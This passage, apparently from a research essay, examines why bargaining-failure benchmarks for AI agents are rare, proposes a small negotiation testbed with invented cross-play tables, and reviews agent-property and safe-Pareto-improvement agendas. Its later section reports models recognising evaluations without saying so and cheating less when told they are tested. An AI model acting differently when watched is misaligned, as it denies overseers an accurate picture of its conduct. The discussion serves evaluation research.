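Publicity may explain part of this. Leibo and colleagues presented Melting Pot at the main ICML conference in 2021, and DeepMind has since issued 15 releases of the code. Stastny and colleagues presented their games at NeurIPS workshops, which attract less attention. A connection to DeepMind was not enough by itself, since Stastny's co-author Allan Dafoe also worked there. The comparison is clear evidence against cost being the obstacle for simple bargaining games, but it cannot distinguish the effect of habit from that of publicity.

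### The Melting Pot contest and SocialJax

A comparison within Melting Pot removes most of these differences, because its games share the same authors, code and publication. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams. The teams trained agents for four of the suite's games: a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms.

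The organisers listed bargaining and stubbornness among the behaviours they expected in Allelopathic Harvest, where two groups want to plant different berries. They left out Bach or Stravinsky, although one organiser, Jesse Clifton, was an author of the 2021 bargaining paper. The contest offered starter code, $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 worth of computing for teams that needed it. Many teams worked on a bargaining game when a well-supported contest included one, which suggests that how much researchers use an environment depends partly on its prominence.

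Guo and colleagues did not include the bargaining game in SocialJax, a suite of nine reimplemented games, mostly from Melting Pot. Eight of the nine are among the ten that the previous section classed as free-riding, overuse or exploitation. The ninth, Coop Mining, rewards agents for mining gold together. SocialJax includes Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up from the contest but not Allelopathic Harvest or Territory, although Joel Leibo worked on both the contest and SocialJax.

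Chicken would have been especially easy to add, because Melting Pot's version differs from its Prisoner's Dilemma only in the payoffs and the names of the moves. Chicken also meets Guo and colleagues' three conditions for a social dilemma, which leave out the 2017 condition that it fails. Habit or lack of interest fits its omission better than the work of building it or a disputed score does, because the game is easy to build and players can settle it fairly by taking turns. However, this is an inference from one team's choice of games for a suite about social dilemmas.

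A controlled release would give stronger evidence. One team could publish the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and symmetric and asymmetric versions of Bach or Stravinsky with the same code, documentation and hardware requirements. A contest could then randomly assign each entrant one of the four games, and the organisers could check two years later which games the entrants still used. If they kept the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky but abandoned the asymmetric one, scoring would be the likely obstacle. If most returned to the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of their assigned game, habit would be the likely obstacle. Continued use of all four would suggest researchers had mainly lacked a prominent, well-supported release.

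### Welfare Diplomacy and GovSim

GovSim came out after Welfare Diplomacy, but by mid-2026 it had more than twice as many stars and three times as many forks. Researchers have also published at least three replications. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* appeared in May 2025. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also from 2025, reproduced most of the original results and added newer models. *Reproducibility Study* (2026) tested small open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1. The replications partly reflect interest in a published result, but people also use GovSim for new questions, as in Rehm's experiments with self-governing groups.

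Benac and colleagues cite Welfare Diplomacy as related work on commitment, but they built their own game because Diplomacy mixes negotiation with the mechanics of the board. Most negotiation benchmarks since 2024 have also been built from scratch, as expected in a field without a common measure. But language models also make it easier to write new scenarios, which leaves less reason to adopt someone else's. The number of new benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that the lack of a common measure explains the scarcity.

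Two confounders favour GovSim. Piatti and colleagues presented it at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024, while Mukobi and colleagues presented Welfare Diplomacy at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. Welfare Diplomacy is also expensive to run, while GovSim's runs are comparatively short. Duffy, Paech and colleagues write in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that the complexity of ordinary Diplomacy and the large variation between matches had made that game "prohibitive for study".

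Here the bargaining environment is the more expensive one to run, which moderately supports the cost explanation. But GovSim also has a simpler headline result, because the lake either survives or collapses, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of lower cost from that of a simpler result. A small experiment could do so by releasing a playable version of the reduced board from Mukobi and colleagues' proof, which would keep the bargaining problem and remove most of the expense. If researchers took it up, cost would be the better explanation for the slow uptake of the full game.

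### What multiplied after 2023

Language models made negotiation scenarios easier to build. If every part of a bargaining environment had been scarce because it was difficult to build, every part should have become more common.

Hidden information did become more common, and not only in price bargaining. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models secret objectives and let them talk privately in a game of conquest, although the deals they make are not binding. Albayaydh and Zhao also mention Cattle Trade, a 2026 benchmark that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing in a game of 50 to 60 turns. The table compares these features with those that stayed rare.

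| Feature | Before 2023 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties want different deals | Standard in automated negotiation | At least a dozen language-model benchmarks |
| Private information | Standard in automated negotiation | Common in price bargaining; also in O'Neill and colleagues |
| Separately developed partners | Negotiating agents competition | Common, with models from different companies |
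| Deals that bind while talks continue | Supply-chain league | Benac and colleagues; otherwise rare |
| One-sided commitment before the other replies | A weak form in Melting Pot's Chicken | No clear example |
| Losses from conflict, beyond the missed deal | Diplomacy | Welfare Diplomacy; otherwise rare in negotiation |
| Agents with different rules of fairness | The 2021 games | No clear example |

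The first three rows at least partly support the cost explanation. Language models supplied ready-made negotiators and partners, and the features that depended on them became more common. But these features were already standard in automated negotiation, so habit could also explain the pattern.

The last three rows are harder to attribute to development effort, because some of these features now take very little work to add. Zhang and colleagues' general framework gives each party an outside option, but they set its value to zero for both sides in the version they tested. If they had set it to −10, each party would have lost 10 in every failed negotiation in addition to the missed gain, as in a strike or a war. The best strategy would change, but their program already calculates it from the rules of the simulation.

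Giving players different rules of fairness would be just as easy. Benac and colleagues write that players in their game could maximise the group's total payoff or the smallest individual payoff, although their tests used only self-interested players. With language models, a designer could put one rule in one agent's instructions and another in its partner's. The explanation that such environments are hard to build is therefore much weaker for conflict losses and normative disagreement. It remains stronger for one-sided commitments, because their timing rules are hard to get right.

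Researchers have also been willing to build complicated social dilemma environments. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. In its version of Clean Up, agents combine two tools in order from a set of four, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven of the pairs each have a different cleaning effect, and the agents have to find out which. There are 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways to assign the effects. Its version of Commons Harvest has 60,466,176 possible rule sets for how much each apple is worth and how fast it grows back.

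Every agent starts out equally ignorant of these hidden rules and has nothing to misrepresent, so the rules are not the kind of private information that makes bargaining fail. They also do not require the designer to calculate an equilibrium. But the project shows that a complex design does not deter researchers when the basic game is familiar. It also uncovered a dispute over who does the work. In teams of five copies of the same model playing Clean Up, fewer agents cleaned as they learned the rules and got better at the game. The agents cannot communicate in the published version, but an extension could let them negotiate over who cleans.

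Commercial demand may be another reason price negotiation grew fastest. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between AI agents that Google announced in 2025. Companies that plan to let agents buy and sell have an obvious use for a haggling benchmark, but less use for a test of how agents lock themselves into incompatible demands. This explanation is an inference from what the benchmarks cover, and some of them appeared before the standard.

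A survey of environment authors could test these interpretations. Before mentioning any explanation, researchers should ask which games the authors considered and at what stage they abandoned any of them. If cost was the obstacle, there should be unfinished prototypes. If scoring was the obstacle, authors should remember dropping games when they planned the evaluation or after reviewers objected. If most never considered a bargaining problem, habit would be the better explanation. Authors' memories are imperfect, so researchers should also ask for old design documents and code.

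### Benchmarks with disputed answers in other areas

Other parts of AI research have standard benchmarks without agreed answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a spectrum with mathematics and programming at one end, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Open-ended writing is at the other end, where there is no reference answer and researchers rely on human or AI judges. Negotiation is in between, because a program can verify whether the parties reached a deal and what each received, but not whether they reasoned well. If the lack of an agreed answer were enough to prevent a benchmark, open-ended writing should have had more trouble getting one than negotiation.

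Instead, it produced one of the best-known rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, which researchers launched in 2023, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. If model A has rating *R*A and model B has rating *R*B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

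A lead of 70 points means that about 60% of voters prefer A. Voters can disagree about what makes a good answer, because the rating only summarises how often they choose each model. That made the ranking acceptable to developers who would never have agreed on a marking scheme. The voters also resemble the models' users. Critics have objected that voters reward length and attractive formatting.

The same method could rank bargaining outcomes by having voters compare the 4,1 and 2,2 agreements in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. If 60% preferred the equal one, it would lead by 70 rating points. But this ranking would measure how popular each agreement is with voters, whereas bargaining fails because the agents themselves disagree. Chatbots don't need to share tastes to write useful answers, but negotiators with different ideas of fairness may both end up with nothing. Chatbot Arena therefore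 weakens the claim that researchers will not adopt a disputed score, but it does not provide a score for bargaining failure.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) is a closer parallel. It ranks language models on how they distribute tasks among recipients who produce different returns. A model that gives every task to the most productive recipients may raise the total return but leave the others with little, so people can reasonably disagree about the best allocation. The leaderboard is new and has not become a standard. It also involves no bargaining, because one model acts as a dictator and the recipients cannot refuse.

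The organisers of the Melting Pot contest knew that several welfare functions were defensible, but defined cooperation by the total payoff "for simplicity". This was a reasonable choice for Allelopathic Harvest, because the estimated total is the same for an all-red field and an all-green field, and lower for a field split between the colours. The total therefore reflects the waste of a split field without favouring either group.

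The ranking caused more trouble, because it used only the average payoff of each team's own agents. Many high-scoring teams left the other players with low payoffs. In one recorded game of Territory, two agents from the same team removed the only outsider and then divided the land between them. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several welfare measures would have better prevented such behaviour.

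The contest is fairly strong evidence that a disputed score does not stop experienced organisers from including a bargaining game. It is weaker evidence about asymmetric games, which the organisers did not try and in which the choice of scoring rule favours one side. Their data could help show how much that choice matters. In the final phase, agents from 23 teams played 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, and the organisers recorded payoffs for these agents and the other players. Someone with access to each player's payoffs could re-rank the teams by total payoff, smallest payoff and Nash product. If the order barely changed, designers would have less reason to avoid bargaining games because of the score.

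## What it would take to change the balance

A testbed for bargaining failure would have to be easy to build, produce scores that do not depend on one view of fairness, and attract enough users for results to accumulate. Carefully designed rules can meet much of the first two requirements, but contests, funding and publicity largely determine whether researchers take up a new game. Some people who study conflict between AI systems make a serious case against building more scenarios at all.

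### Rules for a small testbed

The following game is a proposal and does not exist yet. Two agents have 100 units to divide.

1. The program draws each agent's cost of breakdown, which is 10 or 60 with equal probability, and shows it only to that agent.
2. The agents negotiate for up to ten rounds. In each round, both state at the same time how many units they demand, in steps of 5, and then see each other's demand.
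3. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded, and they split any remainder equally.
4. An agent can lock in its current demand. It can never demand less afterwards, and its partner learns of the lock two rounds later.
5. If the agents have no deal after ten rounds, each turns to another partner and gets 80 minus its cost of breakdown.

An agent with a low cost therefore has a fallback of 70, and one with a high cost has 20. If both costs are high, the agents would get 40 between them without a deal, so agreement gains them 60. If one cost is high and the other low, they would get 90, so agreement gains them 10. If both are low, they would get 140 and should walk away. The average gain available is 60/4 + 10/2 = 20 per game.

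Rational agents with private information cannot capture all of the available gain. Suppose that every beneficial deal took place, that two high-cost agents split the units equally, and that a low-cost agent got the 70 it needs from a high-cost one. An honest high-cost agent would get 50 or 30, for an average of 40. If it pretended to have a low cost, it would get 70 from a high-cost partner and its fallback of 20 with a low-cost one, for an average of 45. Lying has no advantage only if at least a quarter of the negotiations between a high-cost and a low-cost agent fail. The best achievable average is then 60/4 + (3/4 × 10)/2 = 18.75, or 94% of the available gain.

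A designer can do this calculation by hand because each agent has only two possible costs. This answers much of the objection that hidden information takes a lot of work to build in. Working out how rational agents would use the locks is harder because it depends on the delay. The baseline is therefore an upper limit and does not predict what rational agents would achieve under these rules.

The delay before agents see each other's commitments should be adjustable, because it is unclear whether agents do better when they see them sooner. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, noted that transparency can stop two sides from committing at the same moment. But it also gives each side more reason to commit. In a game of Chicken, a driver gains little by throwing out the steering wheel if the other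 driver cannot see it.

This game has no penalty for delay, so evaluators do not have to weigh speed against value, but it also leaves out strikes and other disputes in which delay itself causes harm. Each unit is worth the same to both agents, which makes the results easy to add up but leaves the game hardly testing normative disagreement, because a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one deal to another when every deal adds up to 100. A later version could include some deals that produce more in total but divide it less equally.

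### A cross-play table with invented teams

Suppose three teams train agents for this game without seeing each other's work. The numbers below follow by arithmetic from the teams' invented strategies.

- **Flexible** agents demand 75 when their cost is low and 50 when it is high. If their cost is high and the partner demands 75, they settle for 25.
- **Equal-split** agents make the same opening demands, but they lock in the 50 when their cost is high.
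- **Firm** agents lock in 75 in the first round whatever their cost, unless they can already see that the partner has locked in a demand. In that case they behave like flexible agents.

Each team submits agents from several training runs, and no agent meets a partner from its own run. The table shows each agent's average gain over its fallback, with the row agent's gain first.

| Invented results | Flexible | Equal-split | Firm |
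|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 10, 10 | 8.75, 8.75 | 2.5, 15 |
| Equal-split | 8.75, 8.75 | 7.5, 7.5 | 0, 0 |
| Firm | 15, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When a flexible agent meets a firm one, for example, they reach a deal only if the flexible agent's cost is high, which is half the time. The flexible agent then gets 25, which is 5 more than its fallback, so it gains 2.5 on average over all games. The firm agent gets 75, which is 55 more than its fallback if its own cost is high and 5 more if it is low, so it gains 15 on average.

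The next table scores the same invented results for each pair. The last three columns show the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules applied to the average gains.

| Pair | Share of best achievable | Total gain | Smaller gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, flexible | 107% | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Flexible, equal-split | 93% | 17.5 | 8.75 | 76.6 |
| Flexible, firm | 93% | 17.5 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
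| Equal-split, equal-split | 80% | 15 | 7.5 | 56.3 |
| Equal-split, firm | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm, firm | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two flexible agents exceed the best achievable result because neither pretends to have a low cost, even when that would benefit it. The firm team exploits this honesty, so a high score can be a warning sign. The welfare rules rank the pairs differently. A flexible and a firm agent gain more in total than two equal-split agents, but the smaller of their two gains and the product of those gains are both lower. If the organisers publish all three columns, readers can apply the rule they favour, whereas NormalizedScore would keep only the most favourable column.

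To measure exploitability, the organisers could pair every submission with a stubborn partner that plays like the firm team. They would need to report both the partner's gain and how far the submission's own gain drops compared with meeting another agent from its team. That drop alone can't distinguish a flexible agent from an equal-split agent, because it is 7.5 for both. But the stubborn partner gets nothing from the equal-split agent and 15 from the flexible one, more than the 10 it could get by being flexible too, so it benefits from being stubborn only against the flexible agent.

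A single ranking would leave out much of this, and a minor scheduling decision could change the order. If agents meet only partners from other teams, the firm team comes first with an average gain of 7.5, followed by the flexible team with 5.6 and the equal-split team with 4.4. If they also meet agents from other training runs of their own team, the flexible team leads with 7.1 and the firm team comes last with 5.0. As with other own-payoff rankings, the organisers would have to publish the mix of partners.

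The testbed can also show how much of a loss comes from the rules. If one agent, chosen at random, moved first in each round and the other saw its lock immediately, two firm agents would gain 17.5 in total instead of nothing, with the same strategies. The agent that moves first would gain 15 on average and the other 2.5, so both would want to be first. Clifton described this double effect, and a tester could measure both parts by changing one setting.

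### Contests, suites, funding and commercial demand

These rules don't make researchers switch from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky was even simpler, and few people seem to have used it. But the contest on Melting Pot's games led many teams to train agents for Allelopathic Harvest, so a recurring contest is the most promising way to overcome habit.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition is an obvious host for a contest on bargaining failure, because it already pairs separately built agents with private preferences. But teams can use its published code to prepare for known opponents, so the contest would need some partners that teams have never seen, as in Melting Pot. The organisers could release these partners after each contest and train new ones for the next. They would still have to persuade regular entrants, who mostly write agents by hand, to work on a game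 designed for learning agents.

A much smaller event could produce a first version. In November 2026, Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* gave participants a weekend to study failures that arise when AI agents negotiate, trade and share tools. One of its tracks was called "Sandboxes and Testbeds". A weekend is long enough to program the five rules above, but too short to train agents from several teams or to find errors that skilled players would exploit.

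An established suite would offer documentation, users and some assurance that the code keeps working. The proposed game would fit easily in a library such as OpenSpiel, but the bargaining games already there have not become standard tests. Adding the game to a suite would make it easier to use but would not give anyone a reason to use it, so inclusion would work better together with a contest.

Money for maintenance may be harder to find than money for a prototype. Someone has to fix errors, recalculate the baseline after each rule change and train new hidden partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, offers doctoral students $7,000 a year each for conferences and computing through its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, but no tuition or living stipend. At the earlier estimate of $1,200 for 15,000 negotiations between language models,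 that would cover nearly six such tournaments, but it would not pay anyone to maintain the software.

Other funders describe work that could include a testbed without asking for one directly. The Foresight Institute's *safe multi agent scenarios* call invites prototypes that improve negotiation and coordination, such as agents that find and enforce mutually beneficial deals. To show that such a remedy works, an applicant would need a setting where negotiations fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a grant area marked as high priority, asks for ways to measure agents' tendencies that may promote cooperation or conflict. Some tendencies, such as a readiness to punish, can do either depending on the situation. A testbed would fit this area best as a way to check these measurements.

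Companies whose agents trade with one another could also create demand for these environments, and shared standards such as Agent2Agent make encounters between separately developed agents more likely. But a company that sells a negotiating agent cares mainly about its customers' profits, and given the invented results, it might prefer the firm agent as long as most partners were flexible. A marketplace operator has a better reason to measure joint losses, because it earns no commission when a negotiation fails. This argument rests on incentives, and the growth of price-haggling benchmarks supports it only indirectly.

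### Measuring agent properties instead

Cecilia Elena Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli gives several reasons to doubt that behaviour in such scenarios predicts real-world behaviour.

Simple games are easy to interpret but leave out too much. In a complicated scenario, a tester may not be able to tell whether an agent cooperated because it was inclined to or because it reasoned well. Language models' behavior also changes with how a tester describes a game, even when the payoffs stay the same, and the classic games probably appear in their training data. A model that is bad at pursuing goals may look cooperative because it misses opportunities to exploit others, which would give false reassurance about more capable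 successors.

These objections apply to bargaining games as much as to social dilemmas. The proposed game is new, so a model could not have memorised discussions of it, but it resembles many textbook problems. Its five rules also leave out almost everything that surrounds a real negotiation, including lawyers, reputations and the chance to renegotiate.

Tilli proposes to break cooperation down into properties of the agents and study them separately. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. In GovSim, for example, agents that considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did managed their shared resource more sustainably. Researchers would also measure how strongly particular agents have each property. One set of questions, for example, tests how language models reason about decision problems. Researchers can measure one property with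 many different tasks, so a quirk in the wording of a single game matters less.

The proposed list has 27 properties in five groups, and Tilli does not claim that it is complete. Several bear directly on bargaining failure:

- whether an agent can make its commitments credible, and whether it keeps them at a cost
- what it assumes about agents it knows little about
- whether it looks for changes that would benefit everyone
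- how easily others can exploit it
- whether it dislikes seeing others do better than itself

Tilli does not label these as good or bad, because their effect depends on the agent's other properties and on where it operates. In the invented teams, for example, being willing to settle for 25 allows a deal with a firm agent but also rewards firmness.

Some of these properties cannot be measured without a partner. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* separates properties that researchers can observe in an isolated agent from "interactive properties" that appear only in relation to other agents. Exploitability seems to be interactive, since it depends on what a partner can gain. A property-based programme would therefore still need some settings where agents interact, although it might need fewer and simpler ones.

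Properties of agents also cannot explain failures caused by the rules. In the invented example, two firm agents go from certain breakdown to a total gain of 17.5 when their commitments become visible immediately. Tilli limits the proposal to agents and accepts that the surrounding infrastructure matters too. Hammond and colleagues list network effects and information asymmetries among the factors behind multi-agent risks, and neither is a trait of a single agent. To compare ways of registering or verifying commitments, researchers have to keep the agents fixed and vary the environment.

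The objection that models are poor strategists has weakened. Tilli's evidence for it dates from 2024, and in the more recent TERMS-Bench experiments, the best model earned about three quarters of what an ideal strategy would have. Sensitivity to wording is a more lasting problem, and a testbed can reduce it only by describing the same game in several ways and reporting how much the results vary.

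### How the Center on Long-Term Risk changed direction

The Center on Long-Term Risk aims to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and it sees conflict between advanced AI systems as a major cause. Although the center has a strong interest in bargaining failure, it came to give test environments a smaller role in its work. Even Clifton's 2020 agenda began with social dilemmas. Clifton wrote that many cooperation failures could count as mutual defection, and used the same four conditions as Leibo and colleagues' 2017 paper. He then turned to private information, credible threats and "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself first.

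By 2024 the centre had shifted its attention to the agents. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed looking for traits that would make AI systems more likely to start or escalate conflict, such as spite, vengefulness, an appetite for risk, and tendencies to make large threats or impose excessive punishments. Researchers would then test how training and instructions affect these traits. One project trained a model to act selfishly in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and examined how it behaved in games where selfish players have reason to cooperate.

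Taylor accepted that nobody can simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether the measurements predict what would happen. Taylor instead proposed checking them in as many accessible settings as possible, comparing different measures of the same trait and seeing which predicted behaviour better when they disagreed. Taylor thought the work would probably be worth more for the skills researchers gained than for its direct results. The agenda still named Welfare Diplomacy as a suitable environment for measuring whether models can find cooperative solutions.

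Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* described three candidate research programmes, one of which included measuring how models negotiate. The others concerned the personalities that models develop and the use of AI to assist strategy research. The centre planned to choose partly by how tractable each programme was and whether it offered chances to collaborate with other groups, so its reasons for moving away from general bargaining research were partly practical.

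The centre's 2026 agenda is narrower still. The centre plans to test for clear mistakes that could stop AI systems from using safe Pareto improvements, a way of making conflict less destructive. For instance, a model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in 2022 for changes like the earlier one to Chicken, which leave nobody worse off however the agents bargain. Usually, the agents make a breakdown less harmful but commit to bargain as if it would do as much harm as before.

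Powell's lottery over a disputed territory can work in this way. In the version in Clifton's agenda, both countries trust a computer simulation of the war and accept its result, so neither suffers the damage of an actual war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the parties keep incompatible demands. Two agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands 50% for its values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a rule to its strategy that if the talks fail and the other has the same rule, they will compete for control without the device. They may still fight, but they avoid the worst outcome without agreeing whether 50% or 80% is fair.

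Another version gives a successor a "surrogate goal", something new that it cares about slightly more than its original goal. An opponent then has reason to threaten the new goal instead, and if it carries out the threat, the original goal is unharmed.

Such changes appeal to the centre because they need not alter anyone's demands. Other attempts to reduce conflict can backfire. Training an agent to ask for less makes it easier to exploit, and training it to hold firm makes it more likely to clash with others. The centre also worries about side effects from its own tests. For example, a model trained to avoid hasty commitments might delay one that would have made a safe Pareto improvement possible. This is one reason the centre tests for narrow mistakes rather than broad patterns of bargaining.

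The invented teams support the concern. If a developer retrained the equal-split agent to be flexible, to prevent breakdowns with firm partners, the agent would gain 2.5 against them instead of nothing, but their gain would rise from 0 to 15. Other developers would then have more reason to build firm agents, and two firm agents always break down.

This is a good argument against training AI systems to maximise a bargaining score, but a weaker one against measuring how they bargain, because researchers need a way to notice when an intervention has backfired. A test for narrow mistakes would not show that a more flexible agent had made its opponents more aggressive.

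Safe Pareto improvements can fail in ways that a bargaining environment could measure. When conflict becomes less damaging, agents may risk it more often. In the earlier example of two AIs that can each lock in a 60% demand, making the fight less damaging doubled the average waste. An agent may therefore accept an improvement only if its partner's demands stay the same whether or not it accepts, a condition that the centre calls participation independence. Agents may also prefer different improvements and face a new bargaining problem over which to adopt.

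The proposed testbed could examine the condition by letting agents agree in advance to halve their costs of breakdown. A high-cost agent's fallback would rise from 20 to 50, so it would no longer want to settle for 25, which it would have accepted before. For the agreement to be an improvement, the agent would have to commit to making the same concessions as before. Researchers could compare demands and concessions with and without the agreement and see whether trained agents make that commitment.

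The centre expects to use scenarios of this kind later. It plans to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between language-model agents, and then use richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, found in December 2026 that monitors were becoming less able to tell what AI systems were doing. It warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring relies on were weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

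Testers cannot rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. An earlier test by the institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The 80% and the 96% measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

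Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report an experiment at OpenAI in which telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. All six models in the study also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so tests do not always make a model look better than it is in use.

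*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that offers some support for the same conclusion. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that this was a test and roughly what it measured, so the result is compatible with the OpenAI study. The author calls the work very tentative.

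Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested often affects a model's choices. Evaluators with access to Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little or nothing about how the choices changed, or by how much.

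For language models, this is a serious problem for the proposed testbed. A negotiation over 100 abstract units looks like an experiment, and instructions that mention breakdowns would reveal its purpose. The organisers could run identical games with four different introductions: one that does not mention a test, one that does, one that gives the real purpose and one that gives a false purpose. If the rate of incompatible demands changed sharply between them, the organisers should not use the results to predict behaviour in deployment. If the rate stayed the same, that would be only modest evidence for the testbed, since a model might recognise the test under all four introductions.

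The problem hardly arises for agents that learn only from rewards inside the game, because they have no knowledge of an outside world to compare the test with. Their results may still fail to generalise, but for other reasons.

Measuring properties instead does not solve the problem either. Tilli claims only that at least some properties seem easier to measure with tasks that models would not recognise as tests. Hsu and Arnesen found their gaps in safety evaluations of agents facing warnings and restrictions, which involved no bargaining. A model asked whether it would keep a promise against its own interest could recognise the test as easily as it would in a bargaining game.

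### Testing predictions in scenarios

Tilli also sees a role for scenarios, because measurements could mislead researchers who have left out an important property or defined one badly. A simulation can check whether agents with certain properties produce the predicted outcomes. Taylor's plan to test whether measurements predict behaviour in new contexts needs the same kind of setting. The two approaches therefore compete for money and attention more than they conflict in principle.

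The invented game shows how such a check might work. Suppose a researcher measures how often an agent locks in a demand and expects frequent locking to cause breakdowns. Flexible agents never lock and firm agents always do, which fits the prediction. Equal-split agents lock whenever their cost is high, which happens in half their games.

A fourth team now submits agents that play like the flexible team's, except that they lock in 75 when their cost is low. Like the equal-split agents, they lock in a demand in half their games, so the measure cannot distinguish the two. But an equal-split agent never reaches a deal with a firm agent, while an agent from the fourth team gains 2.5 against a firm agent, which gains 15. The fourth team loses nothing by locking because its agents lock only when they could not accept less anyway. The researcher would have to replace the original measure with a more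 specific one, such as how often an agent locks in a demand when it would be better off accepting less.
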